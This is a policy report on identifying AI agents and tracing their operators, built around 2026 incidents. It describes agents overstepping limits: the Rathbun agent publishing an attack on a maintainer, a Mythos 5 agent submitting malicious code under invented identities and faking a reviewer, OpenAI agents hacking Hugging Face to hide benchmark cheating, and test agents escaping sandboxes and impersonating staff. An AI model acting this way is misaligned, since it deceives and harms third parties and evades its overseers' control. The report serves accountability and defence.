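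A private user who runs an OpenClaw agent at home could sign its requests with a personal domain, but then every site would see the same name and could link that person's visits. If the agent sent no signature, a site that refuses agents by default would turn it away. A software company could sign for all its customers with one key, so that the signature wouldn't identify any one of them, but then a single abusive customer might get everyone's agent blocked.

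Supporters can reply that websites already sort their visitors using guesses and labels that can be forged. These methods also favour big companies, whose names and network addresses are familiar. A signature at least lets an unknown developer build a reputation that nobody else can use. No central office issues the keys, and each site can ignore a network company's advice.

Sites also have good reasons to tell visitors apart. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figure that in mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler collected 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back to a site. An owner who wants to block such crawling may not mind an agent that reads one page for one customer. Peter Horadan, chief executive of Vouched, says that AI agents make up between 0.5% and 16% of his customers' traffic, and that websites cannot distinguish agents that log in with people's passwords from those people.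 Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* quotes him in an item about a product he sells to solve this problem, so his figures need independent support.

The supporters' reply is convincing about the protocol but less so about the lists that people build on it, because a handful of companies can still decide whose signatures count even if the signing method is open.

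The dispute has reached the courts, and the two sides do not divide neatly into companies and the public. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, supports Perplexity, as do Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

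### Design choices that matter for Comet

Some designs would give websites less information than Web Bot Auth does. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes one that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit how many requests an agent makes, without linking any request to a particular sender. This would suit a hobbyist running an agent at home, but it would not satisfy Amazon, which wants to know which company's agent has arrived so that it can refuse that company.

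Bandara and colleagues propose instead that each agent declare its identity, the person it represents and what it intends to do. In return, sites would give the agent the same access as that person, and would slow it down rather than block it if it sent too many requests. This is close to a compromise between Amazon and Perplexity. However, it would reveal the user's identity even to sites that do not require a login. The technology also cannot make a site give the promised access, so a law or contract would have to require it.

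An agent maker can protect a private key on its own servers, but the Assistant's requests leave from the user's computer. If Perplexity put the same key in every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign other traffic. Perplexity could instead keep the key and sign each request remotely, or issue a separate key to each installation. Separate keys would make users easier to track unless Perplexity changed them often.

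Remote signing might also have legal consequences. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents visit. Signing alone would not create such a connection, but it would involve Perplexity's servers in every request to Amazon, and Amazon's lawyers would probably use that in their arguments. The August decision favours agents that run in the user's browser, while Web Bot Auth is easiest to use with agents that run on a company's servers.

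If Perplexity had solved these problems and the Assistant had signed every request, Amazon would have known reliably which purchases came from an agent. It would almost certainly have blocked them, because it had said before Comet's release that the Assistant was not welcome. If the Assistant had not signed its requests, refusing unsigned requests by default would not have helped Amazon, because its human customers' browsers don't sign theirs either. Amazon would still have had to find the agent by other means. The companies could end the dispute by agreeing on terms under which the Assistant may shop, or a court could decide whether Amazon's conditions of use allow it to keep a customer's agent out.

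## Agents that put pressure on open-source maintainers

Amazon knew which company had made the agent in its store, but in two episodes in 2026, open-source maintainers could not tell who ran the agents they were dealing with. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had refused its code. In July, an agent in a British government test invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code.

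Both agents worked through GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. A maintainer reviews the request and decides whether to merge it. Maintainers are often unpaid, and they judge a stranger by the code, the account's history and what others say about the change. The name on the account may be real or invented.

### The refused change to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteers, had found a possible small speed improvement and set it aside as an exercise for beginners. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it, because the project wanted newcomers to learn from it. Matplotlib also had a general policy that a human must be involved in any new code contribution.

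A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request for this exercise. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the request was clearly machine-written. He noticed crab, shrimp and lobster symbols in the account's profile, which suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program that ran Ash. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

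Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a roughly 1,100-word post on its own website, in which it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". He and his colleagues later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

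Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from the account's public activity. The agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack about eight hours in. It posted an apology during that period but left the attack online.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, and the argument was about him, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. Matplotlib's policy, which in effect refused unsupervised agents by default, protected the project's code but could not protect Shambaugh from what the agent published elsewhere.

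The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article on the affair that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks the system of trust worked in this case, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. Nobody could put similar pressure on MJ Rathbun.

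### What the operator admitted

Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, the operator did so by posting a statement on the agent's own blog. The post showed that they controlled the blog but not who they were. The domain control check in the Agent Name Service (ANS) likewise doesn't establish who an operator is.

According to the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix faults in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator also told it to schedule its own work and to write a blog, which they read instead of receiving reports. When the agent told them about a comment on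 a pull request, they usually told it to respond without asking.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The posted denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator never explained why they kept the agent running for six more days.

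They also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that describes an agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to champion free speech and not back down when right, but also not to be unpleasant to people or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

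Like Ash, MJ Rathbun could edit its own instructions, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's prose. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which would have shown which lines the operator wrote and which the agent added, but he received only the text.

### How independent was MJ Rathbun?

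Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave each his own odds.

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | Activity day and night; long posts produced too fast for a person; a personality file that favoured confrontation | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | The operator could message the agent throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
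| A person wrote it and pretended to be an agent | Nobody had seen such an attack before; people often posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents | 5% |

The evidence against the third explanation is strong. Even the apostrophes in the operator's statement are in a different style from those in the agent's posts. The first two explanations are much harder to tell apart, because an operator could have sent a one-line order at any time in those 59 hours and the public record would look the same. Only the private messages between the operator and the agent could show which is correct, and nobody outside has seen them.

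Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the rest of us whether the agent acted alone or its operator ordered the attack, because either way, harassment has become easy and hard to trace. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. If the agent acted alone, it was an out-of-mandate agent, and requiring its operator to approve every post about a named person would have stopped the attack. The same rule would not have stopped an operator who ordered the attack, because that operator would have approved the post. In both cases, the agent was ownerless as far as Shambaugh could tell, so he had nobody to ask for a correction.

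### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules under which agents are identified, operators are liable for them, and victims can trace an agent to its owner. Before OpenClaw appeared, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, have an identifier, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. They pointed out that investigators may not know whom to look into after an incident, and that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compared this to aviation, where people need to identify a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model.

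Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well is not enough, and that agents also need shared systems outside themselves, much as the web needs security protocols. One such system would link an agent's actions to a particular person or other legal entity. This could give others a reason to trust the agent, and give its operator a reason not to misuse it.

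If MJ Rathbun had carried an identifier of this kind, its operator would first have proved their identity to an issuer, such as a bank or an identity company. The issuer would have kept the name private and given the agent a signed credential with a number. The agent would have presented the credential when it opened the pull request, so Shambaugh would have seen that someone the issuer had identified was responsible for it, but not who. After the attack, he could have sent the number to the issuer, which could have contacted the operator, suspended the credential or, if a court ordered it, revealed the name.

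This design would not have blocked the post, but reaching someone who could switch the agent off might have taken much less than six days. It might also have made the operator more careful from the start. The operator had some reason to fear an online mob, so it matters that a design like this can keep the operator's name from the public.

GitHub already has a weaker version of this rule. Its terms of service allow automated accounts only if a human sets them up, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what they do. But an email address can be as anonymous as the account. An identifier would have helped Shambaugh only if GitHub had required every agent to supply something better than an email address. To enforce that, GitHub would first have had to recognise which accounts were agents.

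*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious identity with four layers: a cryptographic key, a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its typical behaviour and a delegation from a human who answers for it. The paper objects that ANS treats the model's fingerprint as a plain label that an outside issuer vouches for, so a swapped model could go unnoticed. The proposed system would compare the agent's behaviour with its registered model while the agent runs.

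MJ Rathbun's operator switched models on purpose, and each switch would have looked like the tampering that this system's fingerprints are meant to detect. The delegation layer is more useful here because it would limit what an agent may do and for how long, and tie collateral to its actions in advance, so that a victim might have some money to claim. But Ramil and colleagues attach the agent to whatever login the human already has, so if that login is an anonymous account, the responsible person is anonymous too.

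### Registration by law

An operator who wants to stay hidden will not volunteer for any of this, which is the main argument for making it compulsory. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who worked with Chan on the 2025 paper, has called for legal regimes to register and identify autonomous agents. This is usually compared to the registration of companies, which must enter their names in a public register and give an address for receiving legal papers. In return, they can own property, make contracts and defend themselves in court.

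Lawmakers could copy this in two ways. They could make the operator register and answer for the agent, as American law does with owners of drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Or they could treat the agent itself as a legal entity with assets from which a court could award damages. The second way might help when several companies share responsibility for one agent, but it could also shield the operator. If MJ Rathbun had been a separate legal entity with $50, Shambaugh could have sued it and recovered only $50, while the operator avoided liability. Such a law would need to require a minimum deposit or insurance, and a hobbyist might not be able to afford either.

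Enforcement is the harder problem because, as Shambaugh notes, open models already run on people's own computers, where no AI company can supervise them. A government could instead forbid the services that agents depend on, such as code platforms, web hosts and payment companies, from serving unregistered agents. Those services would then have to detect unregistered agents among their human customers, as Amazon has tried to do with shopping agents. A victim who cannot find an agent's operator may also be unable to identify the model's developer in order to sue. Shambaugh, for example, does not know which of several companies' models wrote the post.

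### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is a much easier operator to identify. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks in July 2026. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, by AISI's count.

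Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had 44 runs between them and stayed within bounds in all of them.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. According to Willison's (2026) summary of AISI's technical report, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. It researched the project's maintainers and contacted them under invented identities. When an outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It also used a second account to pose as another person who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for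 its independent opinion.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people they had contacted. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

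### Test conditions

AISI's test setup made this behaviour possible, partly through deliberate choices. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms both points for Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction. AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time.

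The prompt was also faulty in some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This may well have pushed it towards drastic methods, but AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

The percentages above are also less reliable than they look. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent. Later agents weren't independent of it, because one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Estimating fairly how often a fresh agent would misbehave would require runs that cannot influence one another.

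Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI, which called the behaviour new, has since produced evidence that the test conditions do not fully explain it. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had acted this way by giving the model a summary of the attack so far and letting it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When they asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often said yes and continued anyway.

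*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Each replay started from a moment that had already led to an attack once, so the 83% figure does not measure how often Mythos 5 attacks people across all tasks. The comparison between models is more informative because it suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal even under the same poor conditions.

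An agent registry would not have helped the maintainer. Even if AISI had registered every one of its agents, the maintainer would still have seen a handful of accounts with human names and no agent to look up. Controls on internet access would have prevented the episode, and AISI is now building them into its simulated networks. A person protected the project by reading the code and not relying on the people who praised it.

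### Proof of being a person

The invented reviewer might have been easier to catch if GitHub could show which accounts belong to real people. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with a digital credential that proves its holder is a real and distinct human without revealing which one. A government, bank or other trusted organisation could issue the credential after meeting a person or checking their documents.

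An issuer must give each person only one credential, so that nobody can collect hundreds. The credential must also prevent websites and the issuer from tracking a person from one site to another, even if they pool their records.

A design can meet both with cryptography. The holder keeps a secret number *s*, which the issuer certifies without learning it. When the holder joins a website *w*, their phone calculates a pseudonym *p* = H(*s*, *w*), where H is a hash function of the kind ANS uses in its log. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that *p* came from a certified secret, without revealing the secret. If the same person tries to open a second account on the site, the phone calculates the same *p*, and the site can refuse. Another site has a different *w*, so the person's pseudonym there is different and nobody can match the two.

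AISI's agents could not have obtained such a credential by themselves, since they had no documents and could not visit an office in person. If GitHub had marked accounts that held one, neither of the agent's two accounts would have had the mark, and the maintainer could have ignored the opinion posted from the second.

A person could still have lent the agents a credential. MJ Rathbun's operator is presumably human and could have used their own credential to verify the agent's account before leaving the agent to run it. The mark would then have correctly shown that a person opened the account, but it would have misled readers about who was writing. The same blog later carried both the agent's posts and the operator's statement, so it would not have fitted a strict division between human and agent accounts. Criminals could also buy credentials from people who need money, although the limit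 of one per person would make this more expensive. And if GitHub accepted credentials from five issuers, a person registered with all five could open five verified accounts.

No credential can prove that no human is involved. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The scheme protects privacy in theory, but a site may still recognise a visitor by network address, device or writing style, and a careless issuer might keep more records than it should. People may also doubt that they are anonymous and say less online as a result. This matters for whistleblowers and dissidents, who need both anonymity and other people's confidence in it. Issuers would also gain power, because a government that issued the only accepted credential could silence a critic by cancelling it.

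Other people would have no credential at all. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have no phone that could run the software. Biometric checks don't require documents, but they raise other objections. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to prove that they were unique humans, to stop collecting data there. An open-source project that accepted input only from verified humans would lose some good contributors, including people who have worked for years under a pseudonym.

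Adler and colleagues recognise these risks and treat the credential as optional, one of several ways people can show that they can be trusted. That seems right for open-source software. A mark showing that a reviewer holds the credential would be a useful hint when several strangers suddenly agree. But a maintainer who required the credential before reading any code would exclude too many people, and verified humans could still submit malicious code.

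### The duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, but it does not require an identifier or a credential. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and releases it or puts it into use under their own name. The duty does not apply if a reasonably attentive person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. It has been in force since 2 August 2026, five days after AISI stopped its runs, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

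The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50 gives deployers different duties, such as labelling deepfakes and labelling AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home could well fall outside these duties.

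MJ Rathbun is a hard case for this law even if one ignores the date. The Act exempts much open-source software from other rules but not from Article 50, so the developers of a program like OpenClaw cannot rely on that exemption. It is less clear who the provider is when one group writes the program, several companies supply the models, and an anonymous person combines them and writes the personality file. In any case, the agent had identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which satisfies the duty to inform people. Article 50 does not require an agent to name its operator, and Shambaugh did not know the operator's name.

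AISI's agents told people that they were human, which the article is supposed to prevent. But the duty concerns how a provider designs a system, and nobody had designed these agents to invent reviewers. A provider can train a model to disclose that it is an AI and test whether it does. AISI's results suggest that the provider should test this on long, difficult tasks as well as in ordinary conversation.

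California's older law applies to the person who uses the bot. Since July 2019, it has prohibited misleading someone online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The agents on GitHub were trying to get their code merged, which involves neither a purchase nor a vote.

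## Laboratory agents in other organisations' systems

When agents in the British tests attacked a project on GitHub, AISI told GitHub before it told the public. Other affected organisations waited longer to be told. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admitted that agents under test had entered outside systems. The agents got onto the open internet either because the testers had allowed it or because they escaped a closed test environment. These out-of-mandate agents were run by well-known companies or testing firms, but the people whose systems they reached had little way of telling whose agents they were.

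### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face's security team detected and contained an intrusion into the systems behind its live service, and recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. The team reconstructed these from its own logs and logs left on an outside server that the attacker had used as a base. The consultancy Forrester says the responders also had to make a high-stakes choice of tool during the incident, because they needed one that worked.

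Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, explaining that the agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers.

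That account changed over the following month. Early reports had described a single rogue agent. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, put the number at about 700, and that OpenAI accepted their figure. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* adds that OpenAI now traces the incident to May, seven weeks before the breach. The agents had already cheated, and they broke in to learn how to hide the cheating from a check that did not exist. This version is still uncertain, because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the agents' transcripts and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had lied.

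Hugging Face could not have discovered most of this alone. Its logs showed what the intruders did, but only OpenAI's records could show how many agents took part and when the trouble began. OpenAI's records also contained the "early signals" that it conceded could have led it to respond sooner.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access" programme, which lets Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their security.

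### Files on the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government, according to *Profitable Panic* in the opinion newsletter AI Central. The newsletter doesn't specify whether the 84 days began when the agent opened the files or when OpenAI noticed. It also doesn't describe the files. Because they were on a statistics portal, they may have been unpublished tables, but they could also have been medical records.

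The delay could have mattered even if the files contained nothing sensitive. If an agent could reach them, a criminal might have been able to as well, and the portal's managers may not have known for those 84 days that they had anything to fix. Evidence can also be lost before a late notice arrives. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would no longer have had the records to check OpenAI's account.

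### The message line at Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. It knew about the agents intruding on its site while they were still active. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the site and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data.

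Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, ran the agents to see whether they would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them never to give up and to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and private records of past tests.

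Epoch noticed and opened a message line through which the agents could write to its employees. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up on its site. Some messages carried the names of real Epoch employees. In others, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the agents claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the test data.

Epoch was well placed to see through this because it knew who worked there, could ask the colleague whose name appeared on a message, and had received the messages on a line meant for agents. A contractor who had never met the staff would have found it harder. The agents also tried posing as employees to get protected data from an AI assistant, much as the stranger called Chris had done with Ash, and the same defence would apply.

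Trajectory discovered the episode when it reread its agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. It said that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, with the model's built-in safeguards switched on. Epoch noted that it had not independently verified this, and it probably could not have done so from its own records. A website receives a request and the network address it came from. Trajectory's software sent the requests after consulting a model on someone else's computers, and a request need not identify that model. Only Trajectory's or Google's records could show whether Trajectory's account was correct.

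Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but that Trajectory admits it lacked Epoch's permission for the test and should have had more safeguards. The two organisations agreed to move the work to a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents realised they were on a copy and got back to the real site.

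From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent the decoy at least 65,000 more requests. These later tests are a poor guide to what an unprepared victim would face, because Epoch had agreed to them and was watching. Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November.

### How long identification took

Epoch got its answer overnight because the operator was reading its own transcripts and was willing to call. In other cases, the operator either was not reading its transcripts or was not willing to call.

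Google's Gemini guessed passwords and got into the websites of three companies during a test in May, but Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, who said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Google called it "mistaken identity" and said that it had not disclosed the incident because it did not regard it as misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against human intentions. Stopping was better than what the agents at Hugging Face did, but a company still needs to change a password that has been guessed, even if the intrusion was a mistake.

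In July, an Anthropic model that was working with randomly chosen websites during an automated test sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police. AI Central reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone into a spam filter, and the police said that a person reviews every tip before it reaches an investigator.

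The Israeli news site Ynet, citing Reuters, reports that an early version of Claude got into outside systems during testing in January and that Anthropic found out only in August, although it had already carried out one review.

| Incident | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Agents reach the site, 20 October | Trajectory tells Epoch, 21 October | Overnight |
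| Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | OpenAI publishes its account, 21 July | 5 days |
| Philadelphia tip | Model sends the tip, July | Anthropic notices, 28 September | 59 to 89 days, plus 9 more before it told the police |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | 84 days |
| Google's three companies | Test in May | Public learns of it, 19 September | About 4 months |
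| Claude break-in | January | Anthropic notices, August | About 7 months |

These figures measure different things, so the table does not rank the companies. Google's four months is the time before the public knew, and the three companies may have heard earlier. Hugging Face's five days are counted from its announcement of the attack; the delay was 12 days from the first known activity on 9 July. Philadelphia's figure is a range because the tip could have been sent on any day in July.

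Some website owners may still not know that OpenAI's agents used their sites. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reproduces a Reuters investigation into agents that used other people's websites as message boards between May and July. The sites included a German-language wiki, link shorteners run by two universities, and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. OpenAI had kept the German case quiet for months, and outside researchers exposed it. One of them, Thomas Larsen, said in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that OpenAI should have reported it immediately.

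OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted that disclosure was slower than the company would have liked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes his explanation that OpenAI was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" and consulting the organisations affected. A company may run its models hundreds of thousands of times. If 5% of 400,000 runs went wrong, its staff would have to examine 20,000 to find the ones that involved a real organisation. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review are not known to have caused tangible harm.

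### A label on outgoing traffic

Every AI company could send all its test agents' internet requests through a gateway computer. The gateway could sign each request by a method like Web Bot Auth and add the operator's name, a contact address and a number for the test run. The agent would never hold the key, so it could not remove the signature or use another company's. It could still claim in a message to be an Epoch employee, but the request carrying that message would have Trajectory's signature.

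This would have helped most where the testers had allowed internet access. On 20 October, Epoch could have phoned Trajectory during those three hours and asked it to stop the agents, instead of waiting until morning. The three companies in Google's test could have found the operator's name in their own logs. The Philadelphia police could have found it in the technical details of a message in the spam folder, if anybody had looked. A victim could also have quoted the run number to the AI company, which could then have gone straight to the right transcript.

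If agents' traffic carried a signed label, the owner of a website could also find out about an incident without relying on the operator to disclose it. Google judged that its incident did not need publicity, and OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki.

A signing gateway would probably have helped Hugging Face less. The agents that attacked it had escaped by a route their testers did not know about, and that route would probably have bypassed the gateway too. The agents also worked through an outside server. Even if the gateway had signed their requests to that server, the server's own requests to Hugging Face would not have carried the signature.

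Other intermediaries cause the same difficulty. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent requests to government sites through a Portuguese web archive. If the agents had signed their requests, the archive would have received the signatures, but the government sites would still have received only the archive's own requests.

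Even a label that arrived intact would not have stopped any of these acts. Websites admit visitors without checking their names, and a visitor from OpenAI or Google would seem safer than most. The agents got in by guessing passwords or exploiting weaknesses, which works regardless of the visitor's name. A site that refuses visitors by default might have turned away unsigned agents, but these agents would have had a valid signature from a respected company. Many of the affected sites also have nobody reading the logs, and the owners of several did not answer messages from Reuters.

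Websites might treat a labelled visitor differently, which would make a test less realistic. AI companies worried about this should build realistic imitations or find websites that agree to take part, as Epoch eventually did, rather than test on sites whose owners haven't agreed, such as a chemistry wiki.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Without labels, people have to infer who was responsible, and they can blame an AI company for too much. Mint, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites*, but the article says that the agents' misbehaviour "appears to have been aggressive web browsing", and OpenAI did not consider it a breach. In their separate search, Cable and colleagues found two crude, failed hacking attempts, against an American education database and Canada's national library and archive. They found no case in which agents reached non-public information.

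The French headline about Epoch, translated as "Google loses control of its Gemini AIs", blames Google, the model's developer, for agents that Trajectory was running. Google is responsible for how its model behaves, but it did not choose the impossible task, tell the agents never to give up or let them act on Epoch's website. An agent's identity record therefore needs to name the operator and the model separately.

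The cause of an incident can be as hard to establish as the identity of the agents involved. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits on its wikis and sent millions of automated requests to two of its services. According to AI Central, Wikimedia believes that these requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May of Wikidata, its database of facts. Its caution is justified, because agents can be active during an outage without causing it, and even a signature on every request would show only who sent it. To make a stronger claim, Wikimedia would have to compare the load from the agents with the service's normal traffic and capacity.

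The investigators who traced OpenAI's agents across the web found identical strings of text on different sites, similar usernames, and attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. These matches are better evidence than timing. Some investigators also traced activity to network addresses at Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses that service, but so do many other customers, so the addresses alone are weak evidence. The matching text is much stronger evidence because the messages appeared at around the same time, before the German wiki became news. A prankster could now copy those strings onto another website to make OpenAI look guilty.

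A signature would protect AI companies from that kind of forgery, since the prankster would not have the key. But a company could not use a missing signature to clear itself, because an agent that had bypassed the gateway would also send unsigned traffic.

### Containment by the developer

The American agencies' guidance of October 2026 takes the developer's perspective, and its definition of a control incident excludes hijacked agents. According to National Law Review, the guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement.

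The most useful practice for these cases is probably the network allowlist, a list of the only addresses an agent may contact. The agencies recommend strict allowlists, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An agent confined in this way could not have written to the Philadelphia police unless somebody had put their website on the list. An allowlist also protects real systems that an agent mistakes for test targets. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers, describes a test whose target had an invented name. Irregular later learned that the name matched a real domain, and in a handful of runs, models had tried to get into the real one. The company normally checks invented names for such overlaps but had missed this one. An allowlist containing only the test network's own addresses would have blocked those attempts.

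Irregular could also have given its target a name ending in .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own such a name. But a capable model might recognise the ending and behave differently.

Some tests need internet access, for instance to download tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI now wants testers to justify this access in each case rather than grant it by default. It also wants real-time monitors that block actions outside the test's limits. The American agencies ask for monitoring of the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, with logs that the agent cannot reach. They also recommend canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an escaped agent touches them. Epoch's decoy served a similar purpose on the victim's side.

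Ynet reports that monitoring systems at OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had found a way onto the internet from a supposedly isolated test, but the automatic stop failed and the agent carried on for more than two hours. The agencies therefore want developers to confirm that shutdown, monitoring and network limits all work before they restart any agents. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

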